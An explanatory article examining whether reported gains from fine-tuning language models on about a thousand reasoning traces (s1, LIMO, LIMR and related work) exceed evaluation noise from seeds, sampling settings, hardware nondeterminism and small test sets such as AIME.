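# Do reasoning gains from tiny training sets exceed evaluation noise?

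## What was claimed for a thousand training examples, and how was it measured?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone can download. Both companies relied on large-scale reinforcement learning. Within weeks of R1's release, two academic groups reported a much cheaper way to make a model good at competition mathematics. They trained an existing model on roughly a thousand worked solutions written by a stronger model, and reported that its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose by more than twenty percentage points. Much of the evidence came from the 30 problems of the 2024 exam.

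In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined whether gains like these exceed measurement error. They checked how much scores on mathematics tests change with details of the testing procedure, and which published gains remain when every model is tested the same way. The paper dates from April 2025, was revised that October, and was accepted by the language-modelling conference COLM.

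### Copying solutions, or learning from one's own

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Here the outputs are reasoning traces, the long step-by-step texts that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The developer collects questions, has the stronger model write a trace and an answer for each, throws out the examples that look poor, and trains the weaker model to reproduce what remains. This last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, give the quantity that training makes small:

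$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the trace and answer, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to the next token. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to each token of the borrowed solution, whether or not that solution is right.

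Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only problems and their final answers, not worked solutions. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) had their model attempt each problem eight times and scored every attempt by a fixed rule: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the proper format, and −1 for formatting errors. The training algorithm then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore has to build on solutions it already finds some of the time, whereas with SFT a stronger model can supply a solution that the weaker one would never have written.

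Nearly all of this work starts from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They noted that it generally matches or beats the larger 72B version and other open models on mathematics. All 21 open reasoning models listed by Hochlehnert and colleagues descend from Qwen2.5, some through DeepSeek's distilled models. Any peculiarity of Qwen2.5, such as old test problems in its training data, would therefore affect almost all of the evidence.

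### The tests and the score

Four sets of competition problems carry most of the argument.

| Test set | Problems | Form of the answer | Worth of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| AIME'25 | 30 | whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| AMC'23 | 40 | number | 2.5 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | number, expression or equation | 0.2 points |

AIME answers are easy to grade automatically, and with a thousand possible answers, a blind guess is almost never right. AMC'23 comes from the easier American Mathematics Competitions. MATH500 is a sample from a larger collection of competition problems of mixed difficulty. Its size makes its scores the least noisy of the four, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scores around 80% on it, which leaves less room for improvement.

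The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model answers correctly in one attempt. Many researchers let the model try each problem several times and average. With $n$ problems and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}$$

where $c_{ik}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ at problem $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. A model gets no credit for its best attempt, only for its average. For a single run on AIME'24, $n = 30$ and $K = 1$, so one more correct answer adds 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. The score can be 50.0% or 53.3% and nothing in between. More attempts give finer steps and average out some of the luck in the model's random choices, but the problems are still the same 30.

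Muennighoff and colleagues ran each test once at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Li and colleagues averaged four attempts at temperature 0.4.

### s1: a thousand questions out of 59,000

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted items left 51,581. To select for difficulty, they then dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set by repeatedly picking a subject area at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. The resulting dataset, s1K, has 1,000 examples averaging about 4,700 tokens each.

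The researchers let 384 of the examples in s1K bypass the later filters because they trusted the source. Their selection procedure takes these from older AIME exams, the MATH collection and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The three tests on which they evaluated the model come from the same families. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K are correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the answers.

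Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The starting model scored 26.7% on AIME'24 (8 of 30 problems), and the trained model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% (15 of 30). On MATH500, the starting model scored 84.0% and s1-32B scored 92.6%.

The better-known figure of 56.7%, or 17 of 30 problems, includes the effect of a test-time technique called "budget forcing". When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. This added two correct answers, but they are not evidence about the training set, and 56.7% is also the best result from several settings that the researchers tried on the same 30 problems. The fair measure of the effect of a thousand examples is the 50.0% scored without budget forcing. The original model did not catch up even when the researchers let it vote over as many as 64 attempts per problem, so giving it extra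 computation does not fully account for the gain.

A week later the same group kept the questions but replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME'24 without budget forcing. The change of traces raised the AIME'25 score from s1's 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems.

### LIMO: 817 examples, then 800

LIMO, short for "less is more", came from a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University and also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The first version, in February 2025, used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME'24 and 94.8% on MATH500. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), also lists a score of 44.6% on AIME'25 for that model, and a new dataset and model released in July. The revised paper, Ye, Huang and colleagues' *LIMO* (2025), reports 63.3% on AIME'24 and 95.6% on MATH500 from 800 examples.

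For the revised selection, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve in four tries. From the rest, they kept the 2,125 that a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved in one, two or three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models then wrote solutions. The researchers ranked these with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to checking words such as "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". They kept the best solution to each problem and used the 800 highest-ranked problem-solution pairs as the training set.

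So "800 examples" counts only the last step. The model used to judge difficulty had been trained on about 800,000 examples, and choosing the 800 required it to attempt each problem 32 times. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about how few examples the final model needs, but it makes the result a poor guide to the resources needed to build a reasoning model without help from a stronger one.

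Ye and colleagues say they averaged four attempts at temperature 0.6 on AIME'24, while Hochlehnert and colleagues list LIMO as a single run at temperature 0. The original 57.1% cannot come from a single run, because 17 correct answers out of 30 make 56.7% and 18 make 60.0%. Ye and colleagues put the starting model's score at 16.5%. Four attempts at each of 30 problems give 120 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 120 makes 16.5%, so they probably used a different number of attempts for that model.

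More important, Muennighoff and colleagues had reported 26.7% for the same starting model. The two groups' scores differ by ten points, or three problems, before either group had trained the model. The revised LIMO gains 46.8 points if measured from 16.5% and 36.6 if measured from 26.7%. Both gains are large, but subtracting each paper's own baseline is not a valid way to compare the sizes of the s1 and LIMO gains.

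### Why so few examples might be enough

Both groups explain their results similarly. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model's original training on trillions of tokens included large amounts of reasoning, so the ability is already there and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues make this a formal hypothesis with two conditions: the model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show it how to use that knowledge at length.

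LIMO's main evidence is a comparison between two generations of Qwen models with the same size and architecture. After training on the same examples, the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat reached 9.2% on AIME'24, while the Qwen2.5 model reached 63.3%. The starting model clearly matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show why. Better mathematical knowledge would produce this pattern, and so might earlier exposure to the test problems.

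The wrong answers in s1K arguably support the explanation better. If nearly half the solutions are incorrect and the model still improves, it is unlikely to be learning much new mathematics from them. It can, however, learn to work at length and check as it goes, which is also roughly what LIMO's word-counting formula selects for.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Discussions of these papers tend to run together three claims that call for different comparisons.

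Claim A is that training on a small set of reasoning traces greatly improves the starting model. Testing it means comparing the same model before and after training, under the same conditions. The claim may depend on model size. When Ye and colleagues trained on the LIMO data, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5% on AIME'24 and a 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the s1 and LIMO sets separately, and it scored 15.8% each time, slightly below the 16.7% it had scored before this training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the smallest SFT sets work best on larger models. But the 7B result is weak evidence about size, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time and the average s1 example is longer.

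Claim B is that a small curated set does as well as a much larger one, and better than a random set of the same size. It can fail even if A is true, since any thousand decent traces might produce the same gains. Ye and colleagues compared LIMO's 63.3% on AIME'24 with 50.2% after training on the 114,000 examples of OpenThoughts and 6.5% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath. These sets differ from LIMO in much more than size. The NuminaMath solutions, for example, are not long traces from a reasoning model, and training on them made the model worse. A cleaner comparison draws sets of different sizes from the same pool. When Ye and colleagues did this, the model scored 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. They read this as diminishing returns, which is reasonable, but the largest set scored highest. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared curated, random and full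 sets.

Claim C is that RL on a small set of problems brings further gains, either in a model fresh from its original training or in one that distillation has already improved. Li and colleagues tested the first case. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL on 8,523 problems and recorded the reward $r_i^k$ that problem $i$ earned in each pass $k$ through the data. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average curve:

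$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}$$

Of the 8,523 problems, 1,389 had $s_i > 0.6$. RL on these raised the model's AIME'24 score from 16.7% to 32.5%, the same score it reached with all 8,523, while RL on 1,389 randomly chosen problems gave 25.8%. The comparison with the random set is relevant to B as well as C, but it uses RL instead of SFT. Choosing the small set required RL on the large one first, so the method saves no training the first time it is used.

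Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single problem. RL on one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, raised the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B well above its starting score. RL on another raised it from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, matching the result of training on a pool of 1,209 problems. The starting model could already do nearly all of the sail problem, and the official answer, 12.8, is slightly off (12.7 is closer). It is hard to believe that a model learns much mathematics this way. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, both for some single problems and for the full pool, to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

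## How much can a score change when the model does not?

A gain from training means little unless we know how much an unchanged model's score varies from one test to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this variation in nine small reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. The nine included s1.1-7B (a smaller version of s1.1) and two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, called R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B below. The researchers tested all nine on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH500, varying one condition at a time.

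### Twenty runs of one model

They began with the evaluation seed. A reasoning model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a new seed produces a different reasoning trace and sometimes a different answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one run and the average of many.)

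The upper figure of 15 points is probably the distance between the best and worst of the 20 runs, because it is too large to be a standard deviation. If a model's 30 answers are independent of each other, the standard deviation of a single AIME score is at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/30}$, or 9.1 points, reached only if the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. An estimate from 20 runs can be somewhat above the true value, but hardly as high as 15. The largest seed deviation on AIME'24 in the paper's results table is 8.9. The distance between the best and worst of 20 runs is usually about 3.7 standard deviations, so a distance of 15 points would put the standard deviation near 4.

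Scores from single runs are unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 64 separate runs of R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24. The scores range from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so someone who ran the test once could honestly have reported either extreme.

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces this variation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues compared averages of one to ten runs, the spread was extreme for one run, still large for two, and much smaller at ten. They recommend running at least ten seeds on small tests and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues set a stricter target, an average accurate to within one point with 90% confidence, and calculate that R1-Distill-1.5B needs 93 runs to meet it and R1-Distill-7B needs 116.

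Repeated runs need different seeds. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a model up to 16 attempts at each problem but used one fixed seed for all of them, and the average often stopped changing after the first few. Depending on the seed, R1-Distill-7B scored from 41.7% to 65.0% on AIME'24, and the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family scored from 58.1% to 76.2%. The smaller model with its best seed would therefore beat the larger model with its worst seed by about seven points, although it is about 15 points worse on average.

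### What ten seeds leave behind

Some simple statistics show what averaging can and cannot fix. Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities over the $n$ problems. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single run's score, due to the seed alone, is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

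The seed variance is therefore at most $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, and it equals this bound only if the model is equally likely to solve every problem. Real exams contain problems that a model nearly always solves and others that it never solves. These add almost nothing to the seed variance, because a new seed rarely changes whether the model solves them.

The subtracted term is the variance from a second source of error, the choice of problems. Anyone who uses AIME'24 to judge a model's ability at competition mathematics is treating its 30 problems as a sample from a much larger supply, and another 30 would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. The variances from the two sources add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$.

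Hochlehnert and colleagues found that R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. The total standard error of one run is $\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.713/30}$, or 8.3 points. Subtracting the seed variance leaves a standard error of $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$, about 6.7 points, from the choice of problems.

| Source of error (points) | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
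|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Choice of 30 problems | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Total | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

Averaging over ten seeds removes most of the seed error but very little of the total error. A 95% interval for the model's ability on problems of this kind would still extend more than 13 points either way. The split between seed error and error from the choice of problems is approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain. If the standard deviation is instead 5.9 points, as in Zhu and colleagues' 64 runs, the error from the choice of problems is closer to 6 points.

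Which row matters depends on the claim. More runs will settle whether a model does better on the 2024 exam, because that claim concerns only those problems. Testing whether the model has become better at mathematics also requires more problems.

Comparisons are in a better position than single scores, provided both models take the same test. A hard set of problems pulls both scores down, and much of that effect disappears in the subtraction. What remains depends on how the difference in success probability, $d_i = p_i^{A} - p_i^{B}$, varies between problems:

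$$\text{Var}_{\text{problems}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2$$

If training raised the chance of success by the same amount on every problem, the choice of problems would add no error to the difference between two models tested on the same set. In practice, training helps on some problems more than on others, so some error remains. For two models that both have the error figures in the table, with ten runs each, the standard error of their difference would be 9.7 points on separate sets of 30 problems. It would be about 4.8 points on the same 30 problems if their success probabilities had a correlation of 0.8.

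Muennighoff and colleagues used this kind of pairing to compare training sets. They redrew the 30 problems with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between two models each time. For two models 3.3 points apart on AIME'24, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0. Pairing helps, but one answer to each of 30 problems is still too little data for a reliable comparison.

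### Settings that shift the average

Seed luck averages out. The effect of an unsuitable setting does not, because it pushes every run the same way.

Two such settings control how the model draws its tokens. A higher temperature makes the token probabilities more even, and top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found differences of up to 15 points for the same model. They did the same for top-p and found differences of up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between seeds, while higher top-p improved scores without increasing that variation.

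These maximums overstate the effects somewhat. Each score on the small tests was an average over ten seeds, and chance alone would spread eleven such averages over about five points, or more for the noisiest of nine models. At temperature 0, the seed doesn't affect which tokens are chosen, so ten seeds give little more information than one. Chance is unlikely to explain a fifteen-point difference, but it may explain much of an eight-point one.

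Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, since a shared setting can favour one model over another. This is sensible, but risky if the tuning uses the test problems. Even if all eleven temperatures were equally good, the best of the eleven averages would typically be more than two points above the true value. Tuning on other problems, such as older exams, is safer.

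Scores also depend on the limit on output length. When the researchers lowered it, scores fell because models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. A low limit can hide a real gain because it hurts a model that has learned to reason at length the most and may not affect a starting model that answers briefly. In the 21 published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

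Prompt format can have the opposite effect and create an apparent gain. The researchers tried three formats: the question with a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template (the special tokens and layout it expects), the question in the template alone, and the bare question. Models already trained to follow instructions did best with both the template and the instruction, and lost accuracy without a template. Models that had only been pretrained, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template. A format that suits the trained model but not the starting model therefore makes the training look more effective than it was.

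### Different machines, different software

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. On AIME'24, the score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points and that of R1-Distill-7B by up to 6, even though each score was an average over several seeds. Most of the 6-point difference could be chance, because five ten-run averages for R1-Distill-7B would spread over nearly five points even if changing the machine had the same effect as changing the seed.

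One test compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, by running two models through each with three seeds. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, a gap of 4.5 points. The paper reporting these scores calls framework effects "generally small (1–2pp)", and this gap is larger than that. But it doesn't establish a large framework effect, because three runs of 30 problems give only 90 answers per framework. The gap is 20 correct answers against 16, or about 1.7 standard errors given the seed deviation measured for this model.

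### Why greedy decoding is not repeatable

Greedy decoding is another name for decoding at temperature 0. With no random draw, the same model should write the same text every time, yet it often doesn't. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the cause to rounding. (The NeurIPS conference lists the work as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

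Most researchers run language models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Because the computer rounds every intermediate result, the order of addition can change the sum. For example, BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.

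The order in which a language model adds numbers depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size (how many problems the GPUs process together). Changing the order changes token probabilities only slightly, but in reasoning models the most likely tokens are often nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two traces can end in different answers.

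Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats, of which FP32 is the most precise. The standard deviations of the AIME'24 scores across the 12 setups were as follows, in points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
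| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation" refers to the first figure, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. With R1-Distill-7B in BF16, the texts diverged on all 30 problems, after an average of only 46 tokens. The two ordinary instruction-following models, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, were much steadier. So in a study of distillation, the score after training is likely to be noisier than the score before it.

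With random sampling, changing the machine seems to affect scores much as changing the seed does. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs of R1-Distill-7B in BF16 on each of six setups, and the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points across seeds for this model, which implies 1.6 points for averages of 16 runs. With 64 runs, the deviation was below 0.9 points for all four models. Random variation can explain these figures without any setup being systematically better, and the differences will average out over enough runs.

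Muennighoff and colleagues had the same problem when testing s1: scores changed between runs even with the same seed and greedy decoding. They name batch size, continued generations and the division of work between GPUs as causes. Some traces were identical for thousands of tokens before one token differed and led to another answer, so they ran most final evaluations in full precision. This makes a score easier to reproduce but no more representative, because it still rests on one answer per problem, and the order in which the software adds numbers can still decide between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

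Running a model in FP32 makes its results more repeatable but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a method that uses less memory by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in FP32. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software from Thinking Machines Lab makes results independent of batch size, but only within one type of GPU, and it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. The paper presents its own method for exact agreement across GPU types. For measuring ability, repeated sampling is a better use of computing time than these methods.

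### Wording, figures and parallel GPUs

Zhu and colleagues tested evaluation choices that few papers mention, using 20 models and 64 runs per score. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed AIME scores by at most 3.0 points. Splitting the computation across two GPUs (tensor parallelism) instead of running it on one changed them by at most 2.2 points. The version of the test had a larger effect, up to 3.9 points on AIME'25. Some versions include the drawing code for a problem's figure and others leave it out, and models mostly scored higher when it was included.

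To judge whether such differences were real, they repeated the standard test and used the change in score as a baseline. For 18 of the 20 models, the two averages on AIME'24 agreed to the first decimal place. Independent runs would not agree this closely so often. With a standard deviation of 5.9 points across seeds, two 64-run averages should typically differ by about one point, so the repeats probably reused many of the same random choices. Against a realistic baseline, the effects of instruction position and parallelism are about as large as chance would produce across so many comparisons. The largest effect of the test version is harder to attribute to chance, and it has an obvious cause, since the model receives different information.

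### What researchers report in 2026, and what they leave out

Evaluation practice has improved unevenly. The abstract of *ReasonBENCH*, a benchmark of how stable reasoning scores are, still describes single runs as typical, and reports that scores often vary enough between runs to change the ranking of models and methods. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) are more careful in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. They sample 32 answers to every problem, use the same settings for every model, and calculate paired confidence intervals by resampling the problems.

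Splitting the 64 runs of R1-Distill-1.5B into groups shows how much such averages vary. Eight consecutive groups of eight runs have AIME'24 averages ranging from 27.9% to 35.0%, so two tests of the same model can differ by seven points even when each averages eight runs. Two groups of 32 average 32.3% and 30.1%, and at that size the seed error is about one point.

Researchers rarely repeat the training itself. Training involves luck as well: the order in which the model sees the examples, or in RL the attempts that happen to earn a reward. In s1K, it extends to the questions, most of which Muennighoff and colleagues drew at random from their filtered pool. With $M$ separately trained models and $K$ evaluation runs of each, the variance of the average score is

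$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2_{\text{problems}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{MK}$$

Raising $K$ does not reduce the middle term. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models, so their ten seeds test the same training run ten times, and Muennighoff and colleagues report one trained model per dataset. Neither group measures how much retraining changes a score, which matters most when two training sets produce similar scores. If retraining on the same data typically moved a score by three points, two models trained once each on equally good data would typically differ by about four, no matter how many times each was tested.

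## Do the gains from small datasets exceed the noise?

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models on the same software and the same type of rented GPU, with ten evaluation seeds for each AIME exam. They recommend 30 seeds in their revised paper but kept ten for these results to save computing time. To judge a gain, they averaged each model's scores on each problem over the seeds, subtracted the starting model's average on that problem, and tested whether the differences were reliably positive across problems. This test accounts for variation from the choice of problems as well as from the seeds. They marked a gain as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time.

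### Claim A: a thousand traces improve the starting model

The model in their results that bears most directly on claim A is s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the 1,000 s1 questions with DeepSeek-R1's traces. On AIME'24 it averaged 19.0%, against 12.3% for its starting model, and both had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds. On AIME'25 it averaged 21.0% (standard deviation 5.5) against 7.3% (3.4). The gains are 6.7 and 13.7 points, and their standard errors from seed luck alone are

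$$\sqrt{\frac{3.2^2+3.2^2}{10}} \approx 1.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{5.5^2+3.4^2}{10}} \approx 2.0$$

Seed luck cannot explain gains of nearly five and nearly seven standard errors.

The choice of problems also adds error. The average gain over the 60 problems of both exams is 10.2 points. If the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across problems, the full standard error of that average is about 2.8 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the gain is still 2.6 standard errors, so claim A still holds for this model. However, the gain is small compared with the published gains for larger models, and s1.1-7B still fails four out of five problems.

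The famous results come from models with 32 billion parameters, and this table includes neither LIMO nor any 32B model. The revised paper adds a comparison of 32B models, but its discussion covers OpenThinker and several others, not LIMO or s1.1-32B. The scores given here for those two models come from the teams that built them.

Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1-32B one attempt at each AIME'24 problem, and it solved 15 where its starting model had solved 8. The strength of this evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If s1-32B solved seven new problems and lost none, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 64 tries. If it gained nine and lost two, they would do so about once in 15. MATH500 gives much better evidence. The score rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, or 43 more problems out of 500, which is more than four standard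 errors even without matching the two models' results problem by problem.

On AIME'25, s1.1-32B scored 50.0% and LIMO scored 44.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues list no AIME'25 score for the starting model, so the gain can't be calculated from their table. But neither team measured that model above 26.7% on AIME'24, and it would have to score far higher on AIME'25 for there to be no gain.

### Claim B: a chosen thousand against a random thousand

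To test their selection method, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same 32B model on four alternatives to s1K. They calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference in points between each alternative and s1K. A negative difference means the alternative did worse.

| Training set | AIME'24 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | −27 to −3 | −4.8 to 0.0 | −12.6 to +2.5 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | −40.0 to −10.0 | −4.0 to +0.2 | −10.1 to +5.1 |
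| 1,000 with the longest traces | −36.7 to 0.0 | −5.0 to −0.2 | −5.1 to +10.1 |
| All 59,000 | −13.3 to +20.0 | −2.6 to +2.2 | −6.6 to +8.6 |

The model trained on a random thousand examples scored 36.7% on AIME'24, against 50.0% for the model trained on s1K. The bootstrap interval for the difference, −27 to −3 points, excludes zero, but the difference is only four problems out of 30. That interval is possible only if the s1K model solved four problems that the other model missed, and missed none that the other solved. Redrawing the 30 problems can then never produce a result in favour of the random set, so the bootstrap makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A simpler test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Two equally good models would split four disagreements 4–0, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

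The intervals also don't account for chance in training, including which thousand examples the random draw produced. The random set also scored lower on the other two tests, but those intervals reach or cross zero. Careful selection probably helps, since all three results favor it, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much.

The comparison with all 59,000 examples is even weaker evidence of equality. The model trained on the full set scored 53.3% on AIME'24, but the interval is too wide to show that the two sets are equally good. MATH500 limits the difference to about two and a half points. However, both models score around 93% there, and even the model trained on a random thousand examples scores 90.6%, so the test can reveal little difference between them.

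### Claim B: small sets against large ones

Comparisons between datasets also depend on how well each model was trained. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited their training examples to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them, the model trained on the same thousand examples scored 30.0% on AIME'24 instead of 50.0%. A researcher who trains a model on a rival dataset with unsuitable settings can easily blame the data for the low score.

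Something like this may have happened in LIMO's comparison with OpenThoughts. On AIME'24, Ye and colleagues' model trained on the OpenThoughts data scored 50.2%, while LIMO scored 63.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two 32B models from the OpenThinker series, which the OpenThoughts team trained on its own data, and found scores of 71.3% and 68.5%. Both are above LIMO's score and at least 18 points above that of Ye and colleagues' OpenThoughts model. The test conditions differ, so these results don't prove that the larger dataset is better, but they leave little reason to think it is worse.

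The 6.5% for NuminaMath, the other large set, is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size, because NuminaMath's solutions are not long reasoning traces. Its questions do not explain the low score either. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for questions from 21 mathematical sources and trained a 7B Qwen model on each set. The model trained on NuminaMath's questions scored almost as high as the one trained on questions from the best source.

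DeepSeek's R1-Distill-32B, which learned from 800,000 examples, presents a similar problem. Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME'24 score as 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. Their s1.1-32B, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7%, which is about 16 points below the first figure but practically level with the second.

Models with 7 billion parameters can be compared more directly because several teams started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows results from outside tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues alongside the scores Guha and colleagues published for their own series of models.

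| Training set | Examples | AIME'24, outside test | AIME'24, developers' test | AIME'25, developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K with R1 traces | 1,000 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 19.3 to 23.0 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 53.0 | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | – | 69.0 | 53.3 |

Training on 1,000 examples works about as well here as training on 17,000, which supports the case for small sets. But it falls 11.5 points short of training on 114,000 on AIME'24. That gap is nearly four times the standard error due to random seeds, even if the OpenThoughts model varied as much as the most variable model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested. The gap is smaller on AIME'25, where s1.1-7B scored 21.0% in the outside test and the OpenThoughts developers reported 25.3% for their model.

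The datasets in the table differ in more than size. The 114,000 examples include 20,000 on programming, and the team removed traces with wrong answers. For OpenThoughts2, the team tried 26 sources of questions and kept those that performed best. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the resulting model did worse than its predecessor on tests its developers had not reported, and they suspect that the data selection overfitted the reported tests. OpenThoughts3 is only a fifth larger than OpenThoughts2, yet the AIME'25 score rose by almost 15 points. Better questions and the use of a different model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, to write the traces probably account for most of that gain.

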